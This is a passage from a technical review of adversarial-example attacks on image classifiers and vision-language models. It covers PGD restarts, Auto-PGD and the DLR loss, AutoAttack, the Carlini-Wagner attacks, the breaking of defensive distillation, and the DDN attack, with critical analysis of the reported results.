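A neural network's loss can have many local maxima inside the ball, and a gradient attack may stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running ℓ∞ PGD from many starting points on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, both normally and adversarially trained. In one experiment, they tracked the cross-entropy loss over 20 runs from random points around the same image. In another, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset until the loss levelled off.

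The loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, but the runs ended at different points. The maxima were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along the line from one maximum to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

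So on these networks a single run usually reaches about as high a loss as any other. That loss may still be well below the true maximum, because every run could miss the same higher peak. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist, and only conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their evidence covers one loss function and ten images. They didn't repeat the experiment in ℓ1 or ℓ2, so the result can't show that ℓ∞ has an unusually favourable loss surface.

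Restarts can still help when runs reach similar losses. An attack succeeds when the label changes, and for an image close to the decision boundary, a small difference in loss can decide whether it does. If each run has a 1 in 200 chance of success, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent runs will succeed.

In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), raising the number of steps to 100 lowered a CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator who used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts got 52.9%. That evaluation covered only 1,000 images, so chance could account for a point or two of the gap, but probably not all of it. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that restarts help most attacks, especially against models trained for robustness.

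Restarts may matter less when the aim is only to rank models. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using three random starts per image raised PGD's success rates on several image models but did not change how the paper's two designs compared.

### Where fixed steps and cross-entropy fail

Ordinary gradient ascent slows down near a maximum because the gradient shrinks, but a sign step discards the gradient's size and stays the same length, so it can keep overshooting. If the loss is highest when a coordinate has moved by 5/255, steps of 2/255 take it to 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255, and then it alternates between 4/255 and 6/255, never getting closer than 1/255 to the maximum. A coordinate whose best value lies at or beyond the cap doesn't have this problem, because clipping holds it at the cap.

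An error of 1/255 in one coordinate hardly matters, but thousands of coordinates can oscillate together, and each one changes the gradients of the others. Smaller steps reduce the oscillation but explore less of the ball. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that with a fixed step size the loss levelled off after a few iterations, except when the steps were extremely small, and those gave no better results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength.

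Cross-entropy can fail more badly. Its gradient is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where z is a logit, p is a probability and the sum runs over the wrong classes. If the model is very confident, p_y is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and the whole gradient almost vanishes. A tiny gradient would do no harm, because the attack uses only its sign. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and a wrong class's probability becomes exactly zero when its logit is roughly a hundred below the correct one. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack stops moving.

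Multiplying all of a model's logits by a constant leaves every prediction unchanged but can trigger this failure. Croce and Hein showed this by dividing the logits of a published CIFAR-10 defence by a constant. Before the division, nearly every gradient entry was zero and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Afterwards, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

### Auto-PGD and a loss that ignores scale

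Croce and Hein start Auto-PGD (APGD) with a step size of 2ε, which is large enough to move any coordinate from one end of its allowed range to the other. The attack then reduces the step size as progress slows, so it first explores the whole ball and later refines the best point it has found. The attacker sets only the number of iterations.

For a run of 100 iterations, the checks come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step at a check if either of these conditions holds:

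- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The best loss hasn't improved since the last check, and the step size did not change at that check.

After each halving, the search resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. At ε = 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255, and eight halvings would reduce it to a sixteenth of 1/255.

APGD also adds momentum. It moves each coordinate three quarters of the way to where the plain step would put it, then adds a quarter of the coordinate's previous move. Suppose a coordinate has stayed at +8/255 for two iterations and its gradient turns negative. A plain step of 16/255 would send it to −8/255, but APGD moves it to −4/255. The ℓ2 version keeps all these settings and takes the ℓ2 steepest-ascent step instead of the sign step.

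To deal with vanishing gradients, Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

The numerator is the logit margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. The denominator makes the loss independent of the logits' scale. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two classes have 6 and 4, the loss is −4/6, or about −0.67. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change this loss, but the wrong classes' probabilities fall to zero, and so does the cross-entropy gradient. The denominator also favours points where one wrong class has a logit close to the correct class's and much higher than the third class's, which is where the label is likely to change.

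Croce and Hein compared the algorithms and losses on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, with 100 iterations and five restarts per attack. Of the six PGD versions they tried, the one with momentum and a step of ε/4 most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. The table gives the average robust accuracy over all 43 models.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
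| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing PGD with APGD lowered the average by one or two points, while replacing cross-entropy with the logit margin or DLR lowered it by four to five and a half. For ℓ∞ attacks on these models, the loss therefore mattered more than the step-size rule. The logit margin did nearly as well as DLR on average but failed more severely on individual models, by up to 21 points. On the models trained for ℓ2 robustness, the three losses gave almost the same results.

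At least one version of PGD outperformed APGD on a minority of models, mainly defences with misleading gradients, where a fixed step of 2ε worked best. A step that large jumps across the ball each time, and Croce and Hein compare this to a random search partly guided by the gradient.

### AutoAttack

No single attack worked on every defence, so Croce and Hein combined four into AutoAttack, with all settings fixed in advance:

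- APGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 iterations.
- APGD on a targeted form of DLR, with one run of 100 iterations for each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. For such an image, the two APGD attacks alone compute 1,000 gradients, fifty times as many as one run of 20-step PGD.

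Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, 43 trained for ℓ∞ robustness and six for ℓ2. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 iterations.

The targeted DLR attack was the most effective of the four overall, and was never more than 12 points worse than the best. Cross-entropy APGD was up to 89 points worse, leaving one CIFAR-10 model with 89.48% accuracy when the targeted DLR attack reduced it to zero. Square Attack was strongest on MNIST and on a defence whose gradients are uninformative because its output jumps abruptly as the input changes.

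All 13 large drops were in ℓ∞. The six ℓ2 models fell by 0.1 to 6.8 points. So ℓ∞ evaluations can still be badly wrong, even though the step is simple. But six models are too few to conclude that ℓ2 evaluations are more reliable. Cross-entropy APGD came within about three points of the full ensemble on all six, which suggests that vanishing gradients, a problem for several ℓ∞ defences, were not a problem for these models.

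On ordinary adversarially trained models, simpler attacks were already almost as strong as AutoAttack, which lowered the reported accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Their conjecture about PGD holds up fairly well on such models, but attacks with other losses found far more adversarial examples on other defences.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made AutoAttack the standard test for a public leaderboard that ranks models by their robustness to ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. The leaderboard had more than 120 entries at the time of the paper.

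### Attacks and budgets in 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations of vision-language models, which take both images and text, still use these attacks. Many of the models contain CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) reports tests of CLIP models under ten-step PGD at 4/255 and 8/255, which it treats as large budgets. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports results at 2/255.

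*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) uses budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. Its AutoAttack tests run only the two APGD attacks, which it says keeps the amount of computation manageable. They omit FAB and Square Attack, so such results aren't directly comparable with scores from the full AutoAttack ensemble.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked LLaVA, which connects CLIP to a language model to describe images and answer questions about them. Their basic attack ran APGD for 100 iterations at half precision, using one correct caption or answer to define the loss. Their stronger version tried several correct answers, then reran the attack at single precision on the images where it had failed.

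With FARE, a hardened version of CLIP, LLaVA's average captioning score was 87.6 on clean images. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it fell to 39.0 under the basic attack and to 13.0 under the stronger one. The basic attack made the model look three times as robust by this score. The stronger attack changes both the reference answers and the precision, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

Malik and colleagues also retested an earlier proposal to make models more robust by rewording the text prompt. The original evaluation used only a single APGD attack. Under the stronger version of the attack, rewording did little to help models with an ordinary CLIP encoder.

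Authors usually justify the ℓ∞ norm by saying that people can't see the perturbation. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives this reason, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) uses it to justify ℓp limits in general. Goodfellow and colleagues argued more specifically that a classifier shouldn't respond to changes smaller than 1/255, because images often store each value with 8 bits, which discards such differences. This argument supports capping each coordinate separately, but only for budgets below 1/255, and the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255.

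Habit also plays a part. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting* cites "established protocols" for its evaluation, and Malik and colleagues took their attack procedure from earlier work. None of these recent papers gives ease of optimisation as the reason for choosing ℓ∞. Mądry and colleagues come closest when they remark that sign steps simplify the choice of step size, but this explains why they chose that step, not why they chose the norm.

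Invisibility alone doesn't favour ℓ∞ over ℓ2. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) attacked models that predict brain responses to images. Their main results used an ℓ2 budget of 5, and a pilot experiment indicated that people couldn't detect perturbations of this size. McNeal and Ratan Murty repeated the analyses with an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, chosen so that the longest allowed perturbation has about the same Euclidean length as under the ℓ2 budget. The two sets of results correlated at 0.97, though the order of the models changed slightly.

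Changing one region uses up none of another region's ℓ∞ budget, so an attack doesn't have to divide the budget between regions. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing* challenges this, arguing that the limit on each pixel creates an allocation problem because updating unimportant regions makes later updates less effective. But the problem comes from updating regions in sequence, since an attack with a limited number of steps has to choose which to update first. Ordinary PGD avoids that choice by updating every coordinate at each step, although changes in one region can still alter the gradients elsewhere.

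Some researchers concerned with realism use no norm. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) describes tests of 22 vision-language models on images with misleading text, naturally difficult photographs and adversarial examples derived from natural language.

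## The Carlini-Wagner attacks: minimising distance with a penalty

A sign-gradient attack needs a preset limit on the perturbation's size. Carlini and Wagner designed three attacks that don't, for ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0. Given an image and a wrong target class t, each attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the model classify the image as t. The ℓ2 attack minimises a sum of two terms by plain gradient descent. The same method failed in ℓ∞, even though a limit on perturbation size is easiest to handle in that norm.

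### The ℓ2 attack step by step

Since gradient descent can't use a condition on the label directly, Carlini and Wagner replace it with a penalty f, which is zero when the model chooses t and positive otherwise, and minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(highest other logit − z_t, 0).

If the target's logit is 3 and the highest other logit is 9, f is 6. It falls as this gap narrows and stays at zero once the target's logit is the highest, so raising that logit further doesn't reduce f. The constant c sets the weight on reducing f relative to keeping the distance small.

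The image must also stay in the pixel range. Instead of clipping it, the attack writes each coordinate as

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and adjusts w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image. One side effect is that coordinates near black or white respond slowly. At wᵢ = 0 the coordinate is 0.5, and raising wᵢ by 0.1 raises it by 0.05. At wᵢ = 3 the same change raises it by less than 0.0005.

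Carlini and Wagner compared the tanh change of variables with two kinds of clipping. Clipping the image after every step can disrupt optimisers that use momentum, because the momentum they have accumulated no longer matches the image's actual movement. Clipping only inside f lets a coordinate drift to, say, 1.2 while the model receives 1. The gradient of f with respect to that coordinate is then zero, so it doesn't indicate whether lowering the coordinate would help. On MNIST with randomly chosen targets, tanh and clipping after each step gave about the same average distortion (3.47 and 3.41), while clipping inside f gave 4.11.

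Carlini and Wagner ran the descent with Adam, an optimiser common in network training that scales each coordinate's step by the recent size of its gradient. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions, but Adam found them much faster.

Gradient descent can stop in a poor local minimum, so the attacker can restart it from random points no further from the image than the best adversarial example found so far. The attacker also has to round the result, because image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. The perturbations are so small that rounding can undo the attack. If it does, a greedy search changes one pixel value at a time until the attack works again. Carlini and Wagner report that this search never failed.

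### Choosing c

To illustrate the effect of c, suppose the margin starts at 6 and falls by 4 for every unit of distance in the best direction. At distance r, the attack's objective is r² + c · max(6 − 4r, 0), and the label changes at r = 1.5. With c = 0.5, the minimum is at r = 1, where the margin is still 2, so the attack fails. Moving further would increase r² by more than it would reduce the penalty. With c = 0.75, the minimum is at r = 1.5 and the attack succeeds.

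For any larger c, the minimum stays at exactly 1.5, so a large c does no harm in this example if the optimiser finds the true minimum. It can still do harm by changing the path the optimiser takes. With c = 100, the penalty's slope is 400, while the slope of the distance term never exceeds 3 before the label changes. Gradient descent then follows whichever direction lowers the margin fastest at the start, regardless of the perturbation's length. On a real network, where the boundary between classes is curved, that direction can lead to a more distant adversarial example.

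Carlini and Wagner saw both effects on MNIST when they varied c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when c was above 1, but the perturbations then grew. They chose to use the smallest c that works and found it by a modified binary search. The resulting perturbation was within 5% of the one from the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

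### Why the penalty uses logits

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit margin after testing seven penalties, each with all three ways of enforcing the pixel range. For every combination they ran 20 steps of binary search over c, with 10,000 iterations of Adam at each step. That is 200,000 gradient computations to attack one image with one target, compared with about 1,000 for the two APGD attacks in AutoAttack. Most of the iterations probably added little, because in 92% of cases Adam came within 5% of the optimum in the first 1,000 iterations.

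The table gives the average ℓ2 distortion on MNIST for four of the penalties with the tanh variables, and the success rate in brackets. The best case targets the easiest wrong class to reach, the average case targets a random wrong class, and the worst case targets the hardest. Here p_t is the probability that the model assigns to the target class.

| Penalty | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
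|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| Cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| Probability margin | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| Shortfall of p_t below ½ | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |

The average distortions include only successful attacks, so they make the probability margin look better than it should in the worst case, where it has the smallest distortion but succeeded on fewer than one image in five.

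Penalties based on probabilities failed because no single c suits the whole search. Along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly; the correlation exceeded 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, flat near the image and steep near the boundary. The search needs a very large c to make progress on the flat part, but on the steep part the same c makes the penalty outweigh the distance term. The average c for the shortfall penalty was a million.

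Carlini and Wagner give the same explanation for cross-entropy. They report that its gradient averaged 2⁻²⁰ near the image and 2⁻¹, about half a million times larger, at the nearest adversarial example. This is hard to reconcile with the formula for targeted cross-entropy, −log p_t. When the model is confident in the correct class y, the gradient of this loss is close to ∇z_y − ∇z_t, which isn't small. The gradient does vanish in an untargeted attack, which pushes down p_y instead of pushing up p_t.

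The results don't fit the explanation either. The text describes cross-entropy as the worst of the seven objectives, but in the table it succeeded on every image, with distortions 25% to 29% above those of the logit margin. A milder defect could account for that gap. Cross-entropy keeps falling after the label changes, while the logit margin stops at zero, so if c is larger than necessary, a search using cross-entropy keeps adding distortion to gain confidence.

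Even the gap of 25% to 29% may be overstated, because the table may give squared distances. In the paper's main results, the ℓ2 attack's average distances on MNIST are 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60, close to the square roots of the figures in the table's first row. If the table's distances are squared, cross-entropy was only about 12% or 13% worse.

### Why the ℓ∞ norm fails as a penalty

Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent produced very poor results when they used the ℓ∞ norm as the distance term and minimised ‖δ‖∞ + c · f(x + δ). In their example, one coordinate has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less, so the norm's gradient is 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The next step reduces the larger change, but the f term can increase the smaller one, which then becomes the larger, and the search oscillates.

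In an invented example of how slow this is, the two changes are 0.50 and 0.49, the margin term pulls each one upwards with a strength of 0.4, and the step size is 0.05. The larger change moves by 0.05 × (0.4 − 1) = −0.03 and the smaller by 0.05 × 0.4 = +0.02.

| Step | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
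| 2 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

In four steps, each coordinate moves a total of 0.10, but the ℓ∞ norm falls by only 0.02. An image has thousands of coordinates, and a good ℓ∞ perturbation has most of them near the maximum, so each step would push one down while the margin term pushed many others up. The squared ℓ2 norm doesn't have this problem. Its gradient is 2δ, or (1.00, 0.98) at the starting point, so a descent step shrinks both coordinates almost equally.

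Carlini and Wagner's solution is to penalise every coordinate that exceeds a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0).

With τ = 0.45 in the example, both coordinates are over the threshold, and each step moves them by −0.03. They reach 0.47 and 0.46 after one step and 0.44 and 0.43 after two. The attack starts with τ = 1. Whenever it finds a solution with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution; otherwise it stops. It also has to find c, starting from a very small value and doubling it after each failure. Reaching a perturbation of 0.013, typical for CIFAR-10, takes about 42 reductions of τ.

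For a given τ, the new penalty is a soft version of an ℓ∞ budget. It penalises a coordinate only when its magnitude exceeds τ, regardless of the other coordinates. The attack thus turns the minimum-norm problem into a series of problems much like fixed-budget ones, where the ℓ∞ norm is again easy to handle.

### Removing pixels for ℓ0

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the ℓ0 attack uses the ℓ2 attack to decide which pixels matter. It first runs the ℓ2 attack with every pixel allowed to change. For each pixel, it then multiplies the change δᵢ by the gradient of f at the adversarial image to estimate how much that pixel contributed. It freezes the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value and runs the ℓ2 attack again on the rest. It repeats this until the ℓ2 attack fails, then returns the last successful adversarial image.

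Multiplying by the gradient matters because a large change to a pixel may hardly affect the model's output. When Carlini and Wagner instead froze the pixels with the smallest changes, the attack ended up changing 1.5 times as many pixels. The method is greedy, so it finds a set of pixels that it can't shrink further, but a smaller set may exist.

Running a full ℓ2 attack for each pixel would take a very long time, so each run starts from the previous solution. The published code (Carlini, 2016, *l0_attack.py*) saves more time by stopping each run at the first success and freezing several pixels per round. The maximum per round is roughly 0.3 times the square root of the number of pixels still changed, which is nine pixels for an MNIST digit with all 784 changed. The code also halts with an error if the model's outputs look like probabilities, because the penalty needs logits.

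### Results on undefended models

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, using networks with 99.5% and 80% accuracy. For ℓ∞ they compared their attack with FGSM and with iterated sign steps, searching for the smallest budget at which each succeeded. The ℓ2 baseline was DeepFool, which treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary and repeats until the label changes. DeepFool can't target a chosen class, so the table includes it only in the best case. The ℓ0 baseline was the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which starts from the unmodified image and changes the most influential pixels. For each JSMA entry, the table reports the better of two versions.

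| Attack | MNIST, best case | MNIST, average case | CIFAR-10, best case | CIFAR-10, average case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.0092 | 0.013 |
| Iterated sign steps | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.0078 | 0.014 |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| DeepFool | 2.11 | none | 0.85 | none |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ0 | 8.5 | 16 | 5.9 | 13 |
| JSMA | 17 | 45 | 20 | 58 |

All of these attacks succeeded on every image, but FGSM with random targets found an adversarial example for 42% of MNIST images and 51% of CIFAR-10 images, even when any budget was allowed.

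In ℓ∞, the more complex new attack produced average-case perturbations 16% smaller than iterated sign steps did on MNIST and 7% smaller on CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 best case, however, iterated sign steps produced perturbations 15% smaller than the new attack's, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the new attacks are never worse than earlier ones. The improvement was much larger in ℓ2, where the new attack's perturbations were a third smaller than DeepFool's on MNIST and a fifth the size on CIFAR-10.

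The ℓ∞ gap was wider on ImageNet, where the model was Inception v3. In the untargeted setting, the Carlini-Wagner attack, FGSM and the iterated sign attack all had an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.004. With random targets, the average was 0.006 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.01 for the iterated sign attack. With the least likely class as the target, the averages were 0.01 and 0.03. The baseline's settings may explain part of this gap, because the iterated sign attack used a fixed step of 1/256, or about 0.004, which is coarse when the best perturbation is 0.006.

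Carlini and Wagner say they could give an ImageNet photograph any label by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. This changes each pixel by at most 1/255, or 0.0039. That matches the untargeted average but is smaller than the 0.006 that random targets needed. The claim may hold for some images and labels, but not for a typical pair.

On ImageNet, the average ℓ2 distance without a target was 0.32 for the new attack and 0.91 for DeepFool. The ℓ0 attack changed 48 of about 89,000 pixels without a target, 410 with a random target and 5,200 when the target was the least likely class. JSMA couldn't run on images of this size because it examines every pair of coordinates.

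The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks improved on earlier ones but were typically 10 to 100 times slower, and about 10 times slower than iterated sign steps. Carlini and Wagner gave no exact timings because they had parallelised some attacks and not others, but no attack took more than a few minutes per image. That is fast enough for an attacker but too slow for generating examples during training, as *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) points out.

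### Does the ℓ2 gap show that ℓ2 is harder?

Careful optimisation improved on the simple attack by 7% in ℓ∞ and fivefold in ℓ2. This seems to support the claim that ℓ∞ is the easier norm, with simple attacks already close to the best in ℓ∞ and far from it in ℓ2, but the difference may partly reflect the choice of simple attacks. The ℓ∞ baseline repeated its steps and searched over budgets, whereas DeepFool, the ℓ2 baseline, stops as soon as the label changes and doesn't then shorten the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner tested no projected gradient attack in ℓ2, which would have been the counterpart of iterated sign steps.

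Cinà and colleagues later ran all of these attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, allowing each about 1,000 gradient steps. The best three of five ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner implementations had optimality scores between 95.5% and 96%. The better implementations of ℓ2 PGD and the basic iterative method scored between 93.6% and 97.4%, while DeepFool scored at most 67.2%. Most of the fivefold gap in the 2016 comparison would therefore probably have disappeared against a projected ℓ2 attack, which suggests that the gap was due more to DeepFool than to the ℓ2 norm.

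The same benchmark gives better evidence about the penalty. Averaged over five CIFAR-10 models, the ℓ∞ Carlini-Wagner attack scored 62.5%, slightly below the 62.9% of FGSM, even though it used over 600 gradient computations per image. One implementation scored 0.6% on a defended model. The benchmark puts this attack at a disadvantage, because its searches over c and τ had to fit into 2,000 passes through the network, and the scores come from two libraries, not the original code. The attack does well with enough computation, as the 2016 results show, but projected sign steps are a much better way to find small ℓ∞ perturbations when computation is limited.

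In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared the Carlini-Wagner attack with the true minimum distance, which a benchmark cannot do because it only compares attacks with each other. They used Reluplex, a program that can prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance, and used binary search to find the minimum distance to within 0.001. Such proofs are feasible only for tiny networks, so they trained one on MNIST with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, along with an adversarially trained copy. For each network and norm, they tested ten images with each of the nine wrong classes as the target, giving 90 cases.

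On the adversarially trained copy, Reluplex finished 81 of the 90 ℓ∞ cases. The attack's perturbations averaged 0.211 and the true minimums 0.193, with an average improvement of 11.6% per case. In ℓ1 it finished 64 cases, where the attack averaged 6.44 and the true minimums 6.36, with an average improvement of 6.3%. On the ordinary network, the ℓ∞ improvement was also 11.6%, over 38 cases, but too few ℓ1 cases finished to be informative. The attack therefore came closer to the minimum in ℓ1 than in ℓ∞. This fits the account of the penalty, since the ℓ1 norm, like the squared ℓ2 norm, pushes every changed coordinate towards zero. But the comparison uses only ten images, and the attack may have done worst on the unfinished cases.

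In many cases the true minimum distance was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. Carlini and colleagues traced this to local minima, where descent had started in a direction that led away from the nearest adversarial example. A small initial step towards that example fixed this, but random initial steps helped little. If the attack did poorly on an image with one target, it often did poorly on that image with other targets too.

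### Breaking defensive distillation

The attacks became well known because they broke a defence that had looked very strong. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to make networks less sensitive to small changes by shrinking their gradients. Their method divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax:

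pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Defensive distillation trains a first network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives each training image, such as 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1. It then trains a second network of the same design on those probabilities, at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when the network is used. This cut the success rate of a saliency-map attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Some gradients shrank by a factor of 10³⁰.

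The shrunken gradients weakened the evaluation. A network trained at T = 100 learns logits about 100 times larger than usual, to make up for the division by T. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When T is set back to 1, the wrong classes' probabilities round to zero and so do the gradients, as in the defence that Croce and Hein later examined.

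Saliency attacks that use the logits directly avoid this problem, but they give equal weight to changes in every logit, even when a class is so unlikely that the change has no effect on the output. If a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15, the attack does not change that pixel. Larger logits make such mistakes more common.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) first broke the defence with only small changes to the saliency attack. They divided the logits by T, took the gradient of the resulting probabilities and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. On a distilled MNIST network, the modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an undistilled network it succeeded on 86% and changed 45, so the distilled network was if anything easier to attack, although they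 had tuned the attack to distilled networks. FGSM still failed even when they divided the logits by T, and they couldn't explain why.

The three new attacks don't need the repair, because the logit margin never passes through the softmax. At T = 100, all three succeeded on every image on both datasets. On MNIST the perturbations were slightly larger than for the undefended network, with average-case distances of 2.2 instead of 1.76 in ℓ2 and 0.18 instead of 0.16 in ℓ∞. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost nothing. Their CIFAR-10 results support this less clearly, because the ℓ2 distance rose from 0.33 to 0.60 and the ℓ∞ distance from 0.013 to 0.023. Distillation may have made that network somewhat more robust, or made good perturbations harder to find.

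Varying the temperature T distinguished real robustness from failed attacks more clearly. The older attack's success rate on MNIST had fallen from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100, so robustness seemed to increase with temperature. The average distance found by the new ℓ2 attack showed no relationship with T, with a correlation of −0.05.

Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients. They made high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network by letting f fall to −κ instead of stopping at zero, so that the target's logit had to lead by κ. They then tested these examples on other networks. At κ = 20, nearly all of them transferred to another ordinary network, but some failed on a distilled one. At κ = 40, every example transferred to the distilled network.

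## Faster ways to find small ℓ2 and sparse perturbations

The Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack finds small perturbations, but it needs a full optimisation run for each value of c it tries, where c is the weight on the misclassification penalty. Running PGD at a fixed ℓ2 budget avoids the search over c. Several later minimum-norm attacks also avoid it, by adjusting the budget or the weight during a single run.

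### Is ordinary PGD good enough in ℓ2?

Tramèr and Boneh ran PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack on six MNIST networks with an ℓ2 budget of 2. PGD took 100 steps with 40 restarts, or about 4,000 gradients per image. The Carlini-Wagner attack does not enforce a budget, so they discarded any perturbation longer than 2. The table gives each network's accuracy on 1,000 test images.

| Perturbations used in training | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
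|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 10.4% |
| ℓ1 | 53.0% | 52.0% |
| ℓ2 | 74.7% | 74.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, all used for each image | 77.7% | 72.3% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, strongest used for each image | 75.7% | 71.8% |

On the undefended, ℓ1-trained and ℓ2-trained networks, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy by at most one point more than PGD. So with enough restarts, the shared ℓ2 budget can put PGD at only a small disadvantage. The gap was larger on the two networks trained on all three norms, at 3.9 and 5.4 points.

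Gradient attacks can agree closely and still miss adversarial examples. Tramèr and Boneh also ran the Boundary Attack, which uses the model's labels but no gradients. It reduced the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy to 14.0%, whereas both gradient attacks had left it at about 78%. Even on the ℓ2-trained network, accuracy fell to 71.8% when an image counted as correct only if all three attacks failed.

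PGD also tests a model at only one budget, and the ranking of models can depend on that budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places across that range. Some of this movement probably comes from the ends of the range, where all the models have similar accuracies. Still, an evaluator who wants the whole curve of accuracy against budget has a good reason to use a minimum-norm attack.

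### Adjusting the budget during the search

The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) works only in ℓ2. It keeps a current radius ε, takes a step of length α along the gradient of the loss, and then rescales the perturbation to length ε:

δ ← δ + α · g/‖g‖₂, then δ ← ε · δ/‖δ‖₂.

The step length α decreases during the run. If the image at the current radius ε is already adversarial, DDN multiplies ε by 0.95 for the next step; otherwise it multiplies ε by 1.05. The gradient therefore controls only the direction of the perturbation, and DDN needs no penalty or c because it adjusts the length through ε.

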